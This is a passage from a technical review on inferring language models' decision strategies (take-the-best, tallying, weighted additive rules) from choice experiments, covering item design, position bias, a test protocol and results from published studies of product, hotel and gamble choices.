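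The earlier example, with validities of .9, .8, .7 and .6, shows why this check matters. Take-the-best, tallying and the weighted additive rule with log-odds weights agree on 26 of the 40 items. On nine others, tallying guesses while the other two agree. That leaves five items with opposite predictions, all with the same average distance of two thirds. But only two of them separate take-the-best from the weighted additive rule: attribute 1 against attributes 2 and 3, and attribute 1 against all three others. A researcher who used only the other three items could not tell take-the-best from the weighted additive rule.

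To test the procedure, Jekel and colleagues simulated choosers who followed one of five strategies: take-the-best, equal weighting, the weighted additive rule, random choice, and a network model in which the attributes and options reinforce or inhibit one another. Each chooser answered six types of item ten times, with an error rate between 10% and 25%. The table shows how often the analysis identified the right strategy.

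| Data | Most diagnostic items | Random items | Medium | Least diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 76.1% | 41.6% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Choices and times | 93.4% | 80.5% | 63.6% | 35.5% |
| Choices, times and confidence | 92.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 80.7% |

When only choices were available, classifying strategies from poorly chosen items was no more accurate than picking one of the five strategies at random. The selection of items accounted for about 17% of the variation in how confidently the analysis favored the true strategy, while the choosers' error rate accounted for 0.3%.

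Items that work well for people may not suit a language model if the researcher has only the model's choices. Jekel and colleagues selected six items for use with choices, decision times and confidence ratings together. For two of the six, every strategy except random choice predicted the same choice, so those items were useful only because the strategies predicted different times and confidence ratings.

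The distance also ignores how close a decision is. With the validities above, the weighted additive rule favors attributes 2 and 3 over attribute 1 by only 0.04, so a chooser whose errors depend on the margin would choose almost at random. Adding attribute 4 to attributes 2 and 3 raises the margin to 0.44. A chooser who answered in proportion to these odds would pick those three attributes 61% of the time, and would pick them in a majority of 40 answers about 89% of the time.

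Changing the validities to .90, .88, .65 and .60 increases the lead to 0.82. The chooser then picks the option favored by the three lesser attributes 69% of the time, and that option wins a majority of 40 answers about 99% of the time. Making all the validities similar would increase the lead further, but with .80, .77, .74 and .71, one of the sets that Jekel and colleagues simulated, the weighted additive rule never predicts the opposite of tallying.

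Diagnostic items are unusual by design, and people may change strategy over a session full of them. Jekel and colleagues suggest mixing in other items to prevent this. A language model that gets each item in a new conversation does not see the earlier ones, so they cannot change its strategy.

### What counts as one participant

Repeated answers from a language model are more like repeated answers from one forgetful person than answers from many different people. For classification, it is best to treat each combination of model version, prompt template, persona and reasoning setting as one participant. Changing any of these could change the strategy, so a researcher should classify each combination separately before pooling any of them. Participants that differ only in persona are still not independent, because they share the same network.

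Sampling the same items more often is no substitute for adding new ones. If an experiment has J items with r samples each, the variance of the average result is roughly

σ²(items)/J + σ²(samples)/(J × r)

More samples shrink only the second term. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) faced this limit in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, where they measured how much extra a model would pay for a product with a marketing claim. They raised the product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Each condition had 1,152 trials but only six pairs of products. When the claim described the product as a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted a premium of 12.9% overall, but the estimates for individual pairs ranged from 10% to more than 26%. Buecheler and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole product pairs instead of single answers.

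### Temperature and token probabilities

A language model's execution error depends partly on the temperature, because sampling sometimes produces the answer the model favors less, and does so more often at higher temperatures. Researchers should therefore compare execution errors only at the same temperature. Near zero, errors from sampling disappear. The mismatches that remain are the ones that count against the strategy, because on those items the model favors an answer the strategy does not predict.

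In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied choices between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. For seven models with public weights, they read the scores of the letters A and B directly instead of sampling answers. Temperature does not affect these scores. If a researcher estimates the weights of two attributes from sampled answers, temperature rescales both by the same factor, so their relative weights stay the same. This holds only when the model answers immediately, because temperature also affects any reasoning the model writes first.

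Some models have several tokens for the same letter, for instance with and without a leading space, so the researcher has to add up their probabilities. The model may also give some other token more probability than either letter. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two letters.

Exact probabilities also create a problem for the likelihood calculations in the previous section, which need counts. A researcher who reads a probability of .7 could enter it as 14 answers out of 20 or as 1,400 out of 2,000. The larger numbers would produce an enormous Bayes factor without any new information. It is safer to draw one answer per distinct item from the probabilities, classify the resulting record, and repeat both steps many times to see whether the label changes.

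### Option order and labels

Many models choose partly by an option's position. Buchanan and Foster showed every pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs when the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model. Items that separate strategies are always trade-offs, so they are especially prone to this bias.

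Other recent measurements of order effects vary widely. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. With reasoning off, swapping the order of the qualities reversed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs of an experiment on whether models prefer text by other models. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the items in these runs, with a median of 40%.

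Position bias looks milder in some studies. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of judgments about persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three favored the second. However, an overall share near 50% can hide a bias toward the first option on some items and the second on others. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models, and more in people, with 48 options on display. But *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models increasingly favored early positions as the number of options grew, an effect that two-option items avoid.

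Showing each item equally often in both orders keeps position bias from favoring either product, but it does not remove the bias. A model that always chooses the first option will pick each product half the time, and a classifier will classify it as guessing. On an item where the counts tie, the same even split would look like tallying. Buecheler and colleagues excluded Llama-3.1-8B from their comparisons between models because it chose the first option about 97% of the time in their experiment.

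When token probabilities are available, Buchanan and Foster's correction separates the two influences. Let u be the log-odds of choosing the first position when option X is there, and u′ the log-odds of choosing the first position after the options swap places. If the position adds the same amount both times, then

preference for X = (u − u′)/2
position effect = (u + u′)/2

For example, if u is 2.0 and u′ is 0.6, the preference for X is 0.7 and the position effect is 1.3. The model leans toward X, although it chooses the first position both times. The researcher has to swap the options in every item because the position effect varies. Qwen 3 8B's position effect favored the first position in one set of portfolios and the second in another.

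Labels need to be balanced separately from order, because if the first option is always called A, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence from 43 models that a preference for A persisted when researchers randomized the order. But Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they replaced A and B with random tokens. Using both label assignments in both orders gives four versions of each item.

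Attribute order also matters, particularly for detecting take-the-best. If the most valid attribute always comes first in the description, a model that decides by the first difference it reads will appear to follow take-the-best.

Asking a model to reason does not reliably solve these problems. Buchanan and Foster compared four models with and without a chain of thought, and the position effect grew in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and in Qwen 3 8B it switched from favoring the first position to favoring the second. The models also became more sensitive to expected return, but by a smaller factor.

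### Wording and the meaning of attributes

Rewording a prompt can change the attribute weights and therefore the apparent strategy. Buchanan and Foster described the same portfolios in three ways. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated penalty for risk was about 60 times smaller with a compact table than with the standard wording. For Gemma 4 31B, the three estimates were within about 13% of one another. Buecheler and colleagues rewrote one product description in twelve ways without changing the facts, then had GPT-4o choose between products. The premium it accepted ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. In Yazan's experiment, changes such as asking about another AI system's update produced 26 statistically significant shifts in 384 comparisons.

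Attribute names bring in associations from the model's training. Buecheler and colleagues found that a recommendation by "audio experts" was worth a premium of only 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for a recommendation that suited the product. A model may also treat a high price as a sign of quality. Neutral names, such as "expert 1" and "expert 2", reduce these influences, so they suit a test of whether the model can apply a strategy to stated validities. Meaningful names are better for studying how the model chooses products, but then the researcher has to estimate how much weight it gives each attribute.

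The source of the validities matters for the same reason. A prompt can state them, the model can learn them from examples with feedback, or the researcher can presume that the model already has them. Stated validities are the easiest to control, but Jagadish and colleagues found that people may transform even these before using them. Learned validities depend on the examples, and presumed ones may be wrong. In all three cases, the researcher can check the ranking with items that set one attribute against another, though a model that tallies will show no ranking.

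Well-known test materials are also risky. A model asked which of two German cities is larger may answer from memorized populations instead of the attributes. Given a table of experts and validities from a psychology paper, it may reproduce the answer listed as correct in the paper. New names, numbers and cover stories make both problems less likely.

### A protocol

This protocol tests whether a model follows take-the-best, tallying or the weighted additive rule when the prompt states each cue's validity. The cues are yes/no recommendations from four experts, with validities of .90, .88, .65 and .60. The number in brackets is the winning option's lead in log-odds.

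| Item type | Experts for X | Experts for Y | Take-the-best | Weighted additive | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | X | Y (0.82) | Y |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 3 | X | Y (0.41) | Y |
| 3 | 1 | 3, 4 | X | X (1.17) | Y |
| 4 | 2 | 3, 4 | X | X (0.97) | Y |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | X | X (1.79) | guess |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 2 | X | X (2.20) | X |

1. Write 40 items of each type, with new product names each time. Vary which expert has which validity and the order in which the experts appear. Make four versions of each item, with both orders and both label assignments, for 960 prompts in all.

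2. Before querying the model, simulate 1,000 choosers for each candidate strategy and for pure guessing. Try constant errors of 10% and 25%, and include weighted additive choosers whose errors depend on the lead. Run their answers through the entire analysis and tabulate the true strategies against the assigned ones. If the analysis often confuses two strategies, add items or change the validities.

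3. Simulate choosers that should not receive any of the three labels. Some should always choose the first position, the letter A or the product that the first-listed expert recommends. Another should follow expert 1 and guess when that expert does not distinguish the products. It matches take-the-best on every type except 4. A chooser who always picks the product with fewer recommendations matches take-the-best on types 1 to 4, and only types 5 and 6 expose it. Unusual strategies are worth including because an analysis can be biased toward familiar ones. Jagadish and colleagues' automated system usually needed five rounds to approximate a simulated strategy, but it took 20 for two unconventional ones.

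4. Fix the model version, system prompt, reasoning setting and temperature, and start a new conversation for every prompt. Use a few extra items to set each expert against each of the others. If the answers imply a different ranking from the stated validities, recalculate the predictions.

5. If the token probabilities are available, average the log-odds for X over the four versions and draw one answer per item from the result. Otherwise, sample each version five times and pick one of the 20 answers at random. Record refusals and unreadable answers. Buecheler and colleagues dropped one model because 21% of its replies were unusable.

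6. Classify the 240 answers with the likelihood method, including a guessing model and a baseline with unrestricted error rates. Repeat this with new random draws, and resample whole items to estimate the uncertainty.

7. Repeat the experiment with at least two other wordings and a new set of products. If the label changes, report a separate classification for each wording.

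## What choice experiments show about how models weigh attributes

No published study appears to have run a protocol like this on an ordinary language model and included take-the-best as a candidate strategy. Most experiments fit one weighted rule to a model's choices and interpret the rule's weights. Their results still provide some evidence about strategy, because each strategy limits which weights can appear and how choices can respond when an option changes.

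Take-the-best was the most common classification among Banavar and Bansak's participants, even though they saw fully described options. Researchers commonly assume that noncompensatory strategies like this one matter little when a person can take in all the attributes at a glance, but Pachur (2022) questions this assumption in a review of studies on people. The assumption makes take-the-best easy to leave out when classifying models' strategies, because a prompt also shows every attribute at once.

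*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* comes closest to a full test. It examines Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on people's responses in 160 psychology experiments, using the automated system that Jagadish and colleagues had used with human volunteers. The system started with take-the-best and tallying as rival theories of how Centaur chooses between products with up to five numerical ratings. Over 25 rounds, it designed 50 experiments and kept rewriting whichever theory did worse. Both final theories predicted Centaur's choices much better than either starting theory. One is a hybrid that checks attributes in order of validity and can stop at a relatively large difference, but computes a weighted sum if no attribute stops the search.

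This study searched for better theories. The system compared average choice rates and did not classify each chooser's strategy, and the weighted additive rule was not one of the two starting theories. Centaur was also trained to imitate people, so it may not use the same strategy as a model that shops for a user.

*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) is also only indirectly relevant, because the language model only wrote the practice tasks and a separate model learned from them. The study measured strategy with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality, applied to the learned attribute weights. A high value means that one attribute dominates, a low value means that the weights are nearly equal, and values in between suggest a weighted additive rule. The learner relied on one attribute when it had the attributes' ranking, and weighted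 them about equally when it had only the direction of each attribute's effect.

### Predicting choices from attribute differences

Freedman and Toni rated each drug, policy or software product low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option in a pair was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every problem involved a trade-off. They gave the models each problem in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the labels A and B.

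Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems for each theme and each of the eight model settings. The predictors were the number of levels by which A led on each attribute, from −2 to 2, and a constant accounted for any general preference for A. The regressions correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems. The rate ranged from 65% for the reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B on software to 89% for GPT-5-mini on policy.

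Two rules without fitted weights did worse than the regression. Equal weighting matched 69.2% of the choices and counting advantages matched 63.4%, which are 11 and 17 percentage points lower. Part of this gap comes from ties, which both rules often produce and which Freedman and Toni always scored as predictions of A. If they drew the levels uniformly, equal weighting ties on about 25% of the problems and counting on 36%, and predicting A is right about half the time. On the problems without ties, the rules would then match about 76% and 71% of the choices.

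Freedman and Toni did not include take-the-best among the rival models. The regression's success does not rule it out, because an additive rule gives the same answers if its weights fall steeply enough from one attribute to the next. But the relative weights they report for two settings do not fall steeply. For Qwen3-14B on policy, effectiveness had 40% of the total weight, and compliance, safety and ease of implementation had 22%, 22% and 16%. For Ministral-3-14B on software, the top attribute, reliability, had 38%.

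A weighted rule can imitate take-the-best on these problems only if a one-level lead on the top attribute outweighs two-level deficits on all three others. The top attribute's weight must therefore be more than twice the other three weights combined, or more than two thirds of the total. Random errors barely change this share. For a chooser that follows take-the-best with occasional errors, a linear approximation gives about 70%. In Qwen's fitted rule, by contrast, one-level leads on compliance and safety together outweigh a one-level lead on effectiveness. This is good evidence against take-the-best with a fixed ranking in these two settings, but it does not exclude a chooser that decides by a single attribute and varies which one it uses.

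Freedman and Toni also tried two more flexible models. One gave separate weights to one-level and two-level differences. The other looked up how often the language model had chosen A for each exact pattern of differences. These models predicted 80.45% and 80.56% of the choices, respectively, compared with 80.39% for the plain regression. The lookup had little data per pattern, with 400 problems for 232 possible patterns, and it fell back on the additive model where data were scarce.

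The regression also had little room to improve. Two answers to the same problem, from different versions or repeated samples, agreed only 73.3% of the time on average. At that level of consistency, a rule that gives one answer per problem can match at most about 84% of the responses. Most of the regression's misses therefore came from answers that changed from one run to the next, which no rule based only on the attributes could predict.

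### The attribute a model names

Freedman and Toni asked for each answer on a single line, with the chosen option first and then the attribute that mattered most, such as "A. Safety." They compared this attribute with the one that contributed most to the option the regression predicted. The two matched 61.0% of the time. The models had not been specially trained to report their own weights.

The 61.0% match rate probably understates how accurate the reports are. When the regression predicts the wrong option, the attribute it identifies as the driver favors the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to give that attribute as its reason. If it never does, a match is impossible in those cases, which make up 19.6% of the total, and the match rate in the remaining cases is about 76%.

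In a separate analysis, Freedman and Toni inferred the driver for the option the model chose and sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest attribute contributions. The attribute the model named differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Some mismatches are to be expected if a model adds up several similar contributions, because the question of which attribute mattered most then has no right answer, whereas under take-the-best exactly one attribute decides.

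Freedman and Toni changed the options to find out which attribute mattered more when the two differed. They collected 314 mismatches from GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, using one theme per model and no reasoning. The table shows how often the choice flipped when they deleted an attribute or set it to medium for both options.

| | Inferred driver | Named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 186 (59.2%) | 113 (36.0%) |
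| Set to medium for both | 187 (59.6%) | 96 (30.6%) |

Some of these flips would have happened anyway, because answers to an unchanged problem often differ. Chance could explain many of the flips in the second column, but it should affect both columns about equally, so it cannot explain why the inferred driver had the larger effect.

Asking the models differently did not help much. In a new conversation, the same models scored how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1, and the highest-scoring attribute matched the regression's driver 61.3% of the time. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B named the driver more often in all three themes when they reasoned before answering. In GPT-5-nano's policy choices, for instance, the match rate rose from 55% to 75%. The reasoning version of Ministral, which is a different network from the non-reasoning version, named the driver less often in all three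 themes.

The models did not name attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases. A harder test used hospital cybersecurity plans with six attributes. The regression predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices, and the attribute the model named matched the driver in 64.4% of cases. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 89.0% and 56.0%.

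### Ratings and prices in an online shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, come closest to claiming that language models use a noncompensatory strategy. They put 17 models in a simulated online shop, with the pages of two similar products open in separate tabs, and told them to put the better product in the cart. They used 50 such pairs. In some trials, one product carried a message such as "This product is a best seller!"

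The table shows results for seven of the models. Each number is how many percentage points more often a model chose a product when that product had the advantage. In the original pairs, ratings could differ by up to 10 points out of 100. The last column comes from other pairs with equal ratings.

| | Higher rating, original pairs | Lower price, original pairs | Lower price, equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
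| o4-mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 6.4 | −6.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 61.7 |

For most of the 17 models, price had a larger effect when the ratings were equal. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models use "hierarchical decision rules", with ratings first and prices second.

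Under a strict lexicographic rule that ranks ratings first, a chooser ignores price whenever the ratings differ, so price should have no effect in those pairs, not just a smaller one. But 13 of the 17 models significantly favored the cheaper product in the original pairs. Of the other four, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano chose mainly by position, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant price effect even when the ratings were equal. Only o4-mini fits the lexicographic pattern, with a strong rating effect, no significant price effect in the original pairs and a large one when ratings were equal. Its implied error rate is about 9% when ratings decide and 22% when prices do. This would fit the probabilistic version of take-the-best that Heck and colleagues tested on people, in which errors increase as the chooser moves down the list of attributes.

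A weighted additive rule also predicts that price effects shrink when ratings differ. Suppose that a lower price adds 1.97 to the log-odds of choosing a product and a higher rating adds 3.06. With equal ratings, a product wins about 88% of the time if it is cheaper and 12% if it is more expensive, a difference of about 76 points. A product with the higher rating wins about 99% of the time if it is cheaper and 75% if it is more expensive, a difference of about 25 points. These differences match GPT-5's two price effects, with the same weights in both cases. Price matters less in the second case because the higher rating alone makes the choice nearly certain. The same weights imply a rating effect of 74 points, somewhat above the 61.8 observed, but the lexicographic rule fails to predict any price effect in the original pairs.

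A lexicographic chooser that compares ratings first could still show a price effect if some pairs had equal ratings, because it would choose between those on price. The original pairs may have included such ties, since the difference in ratings had a maximum but no minimum. All the models saw the same pairs, so if ties were the only cause, each model's price effect in the original pairs should be roughly the same fraction of its effect when ratings are equal. That fraction is 0.18 for o3, 0.32 for GPT-5 and 0.53 for GPT-4.1. Ties alone are therefore an unlikely explanation, although these fractions are imprecise because there were only 50 pairs.

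The two sets of pairs also contained different products, and probably different price gaps. Cherep and colleagues paired products that were next to each other in price order in the original set, but allowed products up to ten places apart in the other. Larger price gaps could have increased the price effect without any change in how the models used ratings. A cleaner test would change only the ratings and keep the products and prices fixed. The software allows this because it can edit a page before the model sees it. Cherep and colleagues used the software to equalize prices in the pairs with equal ratings. The price effects then largely disappeared, so the models had been responding to the prices themselves rather than to something correlated with them.

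Two further results favor simpler rules. In a test on six models with a wider range of differences, even doubling the price had only a modest effect on how often they chose the cheaper product. Cherep and colleagues describe the responses as nearly binary, which fits rules based only on which option is better on each attribute, such as tallying and take-the-best, but also an additive rule that gives each advantage a fixed number of points.

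When researchers also added a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget," the stated priority dominated the choices and the other attributes had much less influence. A single sentence may therefore be enough to move a model from weighing several attributes to deciding by one.

### Sizes of differences and shopping contexts

The size of a difference clearly affected choices in a larger experiment with newer models. For *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran about 140,000 trials on 12 models. Each trial offered a standard and a premium version of one of 100 everyday products, such as jam or a chef's knife. The premium version always cost more and had the better description. Another model had scored the descriptions for quality from 0 to 100.

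The strategies are easy to tell apart when price and quality are the only attributes and always conflict. Take-the-best always picks the standard version if price ranks first and the premium version if quality does. Tallying counts one advantage for each version, so it chooses at random. Of the three, only the weighted additive rule responds to the size of the differences.

The models responded to the size of the differences in both price and quality. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the ratio of the quality scores raised it by 44. Every model in this analysis became less likely to choose the premium version as its price rose, and more likely as its quality improved. A lexicographic semiorder, which ignores small differences, could explain sensitivity to the first attribute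 it checks, but not easily to the second, which it uses only when the first doesn't decide the choice. For simple choices between price and quality, these results are the clearest evidence of trade-offs, unless the models changed which attribute they ranked first from one product to another.

Sun and colleagues were mainly interested in context. According to a theory of human choice by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, people first categorize a purchase as a pleasure or a practical need, and then pay more attention to quality in the first case and to price in the second. To test this on language models, Sun and colleagues added sentences about the situation, using five pairs of cues. One cue in a pair might describe the purchase as a treat after a small reward, and the other as an ordinary, practical purchase.

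Every model chose the premium version more often with the pleasure cues than with the practical ones, and the average model did so more than twice as often. According to the theory, this happens because pleasure cues should make choices less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could test this explanation on only ten models, because token scores were not available for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both sensitivities moved in the predicted direction in only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue, and both moved in the opposite direction in 12%. If each sensitivity had risen or fallen independently and at random, 25% of the combinations would have fitted the theory.

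In the remaining 62%, the two sensitivities either both became stronger or both became weaker, so only one moved as predicted. Qwen3-32B, for instance, became more sensitive to both price and quality when the cue directed its attention to the user's experience, but less sensitive to both when the cue was about curiosity or an upgrade. A cue could produce this pattern by making the model's choices more or less consistent overall, without necessarily changing how it trades off price against quality.

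Sun and colleagues found that cues had the largest effect where the model had no clear preference without one. This suggests that a cue doesn't just add a fixed bonus to the premium version, because they measured the effect on the difference between the two options' token scores, which a fixed bonus would shift by the same amount everywhere. Cues in earlier examples also affected choices. When eight example problems about unrelated products preceded the question, replacing practical cues in the examples with pleasure cues raised premium choices from 49% to 74%, even though the examples included no answers.

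### Willingness to pay

Economists often express attribute weights in money. If a choice model is additive, dividing an attribute's weight by the weight of one dollar gives the price increase that would cancel out the attribute's benefit, known as willingness to pay. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) calculated it from 240 choices between hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The rooms differed in view, floor, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms, club access and price, which ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 in steps of HK$400.

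One study fitted a logit model, which assumes that choosers trade attributes off against each other, to each language model's choices. The pseudo-R², which measures how much the attributes improve the fit over a logit model without them, was .63 for Llama 3.3 70B, .80 for GPT-4o and .92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they were calculated on the same choices used for estimation.

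The estimated amounts are better evidence of strategy than the quality of the fit. Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$849. If two rooms differ only in price and club access, the fitted rule predicts that Gemini will choose the room with club access when it costs HK$800 more, but not when it costs HK$1,200 more. So neither attribute always overrides the other, as the first attribute would under take-the-best. Together with the close fit, this makes a weighted rule the better description of Gemini's choices when the prompt has no information about the user.

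The models' choices changed when Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini then always took the cheapest room, so its logit model had no finite estimates. GPT-4o and Llama took the cheapest room in more than 95% of choices. Their logit models still produced estimates, but these included negative values for a better view and a higher floor.

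A lexicographic rule predicts price-first behavior, but it also specifies what happens when prices are equal. If the options were paired at random, about 48 of the 240 pairs would have equal prices. In those pairs, a model following take-the-best would choose by its second most important attribute, while one that considered only price would guess. Analyzing these pairs could distinguish the two strategies.

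The opposite instruction, which described a business traveler whose company paid for everything, made price almost irrelevant. Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for the club rose to HK$92,562 a night, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. This is not a plausible trade-off, because the logit estimate is the club's weight divided by the weight of price, and it becomes enormous when Gemini hardly considers price and that weight is close to zero.

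Llama's willingness to pay for club access also depended on the prompt's wording. It fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 after Reusens and colleagues removed the prompt's long description of the club, including its breakfast and evening cocktails.

They also left out four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for which they had found poor fits, a strong preference for the first option or an apparent preference for higher prices. This was sensible for a study of willingness to pay, but the published results therefore cover only models whose choices fit an additive rule and cannot show how common such rules are.

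*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, half of them with two options and half with three. It reports that five models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, failed by choosing the first option at least 88% of the time, whichever hotel it was. The other models differed widely. At a reference price of $250 a night, one extra point on the ten-point review scale was worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $222 to GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano.

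Kireyev compared ratios of weights because a more consistent chooser gets larger weights on every attribute. More capable models tended to choose more consistently, but a model's consistency was almost unrelated to whether it leaned toward price or quality (a correlation of −0.09).

Kireyev also estimated the effect of price separately for ten price ranges, without assuming it was linear. For GPT-5.4, the appeal of a room fell steadily as the price rose. For Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B, price had almost no effect up to about $200, after which the appeal dropped. Either a maximum price, as in satisficing or elimination by aspects, or a weighted rule that gives little weight to differences among low prices would produce such a drop. Distinguishing the two would require testing whether the models ever choose a room above $200 when its reviews are outstanding.

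### Choices between gambles

In a gamble, the possible payoffs and their probabilities take the place of attributes. The standard rule multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the products, so it is similar to the weighted additive rule, with probabilities as the weights. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models and 360 people with a chooser that always takes the higher expected payoff. The study used three pairs of gambles and varied the order, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice.

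The choices of the three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of .86 to 1 with those of the payoff maximizer. The correlation was below .5 for leading conversational models. It was .14 for people, partly because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximize payoff. Conversational models also changed their answers more often than reasoning models did when the order or framing changed. Comparisons between related open models suggested that mathematical training was the main cause of these differences between models. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model.

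We would expect this if reasoning models calculate the weighted sum. But three pairs of gambles allow only eight consistent patterns of answers, so different rules could produce the same pattern. Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory and a model based on regret, but not a noncompensatory rule such as the priority heuristic.

The prospect theory results show how little can be inferred from three pairs. The theory had four adjustable parameters. One measured loss aversion and equals 1 for a chooser that treats gains and losses alike. When GPT-5.1 saw the probabilities written out, its choices closely matched those of the payoff maximizer, which has a value of 1, but its own estimate was 1,000, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. The fitted model still reproduced its choices almost perfectly. Ge and colleagues warn that such parameters may not be identifiable, meaning that very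 different values can lead to the same choices. The estimate is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.1 is averse to losses.

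## Different strategies that predict the same choices

Strategies, like the parameters of prospect theory, can be impossible to tell apart from choices alone. If the weights fall steeply enough from one attribute to the next, the weighted additive rule predicts the same choices as take-the-best. More choices then cannot show which rule a model follows, unless the two rules differ in how often they produce errors on particular items.

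### When adding copies take-the-best

Suppose the options have n yes/no attributes, ranked by importance, with positive weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. Suppose also that each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Take any item, and let k be the first attribute on which the options differ. Take-the-best picks the option that has attribute k, which we can call A. In the weighted sum, the attributes above k cancel out because the options match on them. Attribute k contributes wₖ to A's lead, and the lesser attributes can at worst all favor B. Therefore

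A's lead ≥ wₖ − (wₖ₊₁ + … + wₙ) > 0

and the weighted additive rule also picks A. If the options match on every attribute, both rules guess.

Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule agree on every possible item only if each attribute's weight is greater than the sum of all smaller weights. If an attribute weighs less than the lesser ones combined, the rules disagree when option A has only that attribute and option B has all the lesser ones. Take-the-best picks A, while the weighted additive rule picks B. If the two options' total weights are equal, take-the-best still picks A, but the weighted additive rule guesses.

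The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 are the place values of a binary number. An option with attributes 1 and 3 becomes 1010, or ten. Take-the-best compares two options the way one compares binary numbers of the same length, by looking for the first digit that differs.

When attributes have three levels, as in Freedman and Toni's experiment, each weight must exceed twice the sum of the smaller ones, because a one-level lead on one attribute may have to outweigh two-level deficits on all the attributes with smaller weights. The weights 27, 9, 3 and 1 meet this condition. For example, 27 is more than 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26.

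An additive rule is less likely to match take-the-best by chance when attributes have more levels. Four random weights, with every division of the total equally likely, have a 37.5% chance of always producing the same choices as take-the-best if the attributes are yes/no, but only a 3.3% chance if they have three levels. On a continuous scale, no set of weights always matches take-the-best, because an option's lead on the most important attribute can be too small to outweigh the others.

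Take-the-best also needs an adjustment for continuous attributes, because two options almost always differ on the first one. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) counts a difference only if it exceeds a threshold, which the model learns from data. The threshold gives researchers another way to tell the rules apart. When one option's lead on the first attribute grows past it, the choice can suddenly flip, even if the remaining attributes strongly favor the other option, whereas in a weighted sum a tiny increase in the lead has only a tiny effect.

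The two rules always make the same choices if each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it. Of the log-odds weights in the earlier examples, 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, only the first is too small. Raising the top validity from .9 to .95 increases that weight to 2.94, more than the other three combined, and the two rules then agree on all 40 distinct items. A chooser who weighs all this evidence correctly will then always make the same choices as take-the-best.

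Once the ranking of the four attributes is known, only six of the 40 items give any information about the sizes of the weights. Four of them set attribute 1 against two or three of the others. Another sets attributes 1 and 4 against 2 and 3, and the last sets attribute 2 against 3 and 4. Ignoring exact ties, additive rules can produce 14 different patterns of answers to these six items, including the one take-the-best produces.

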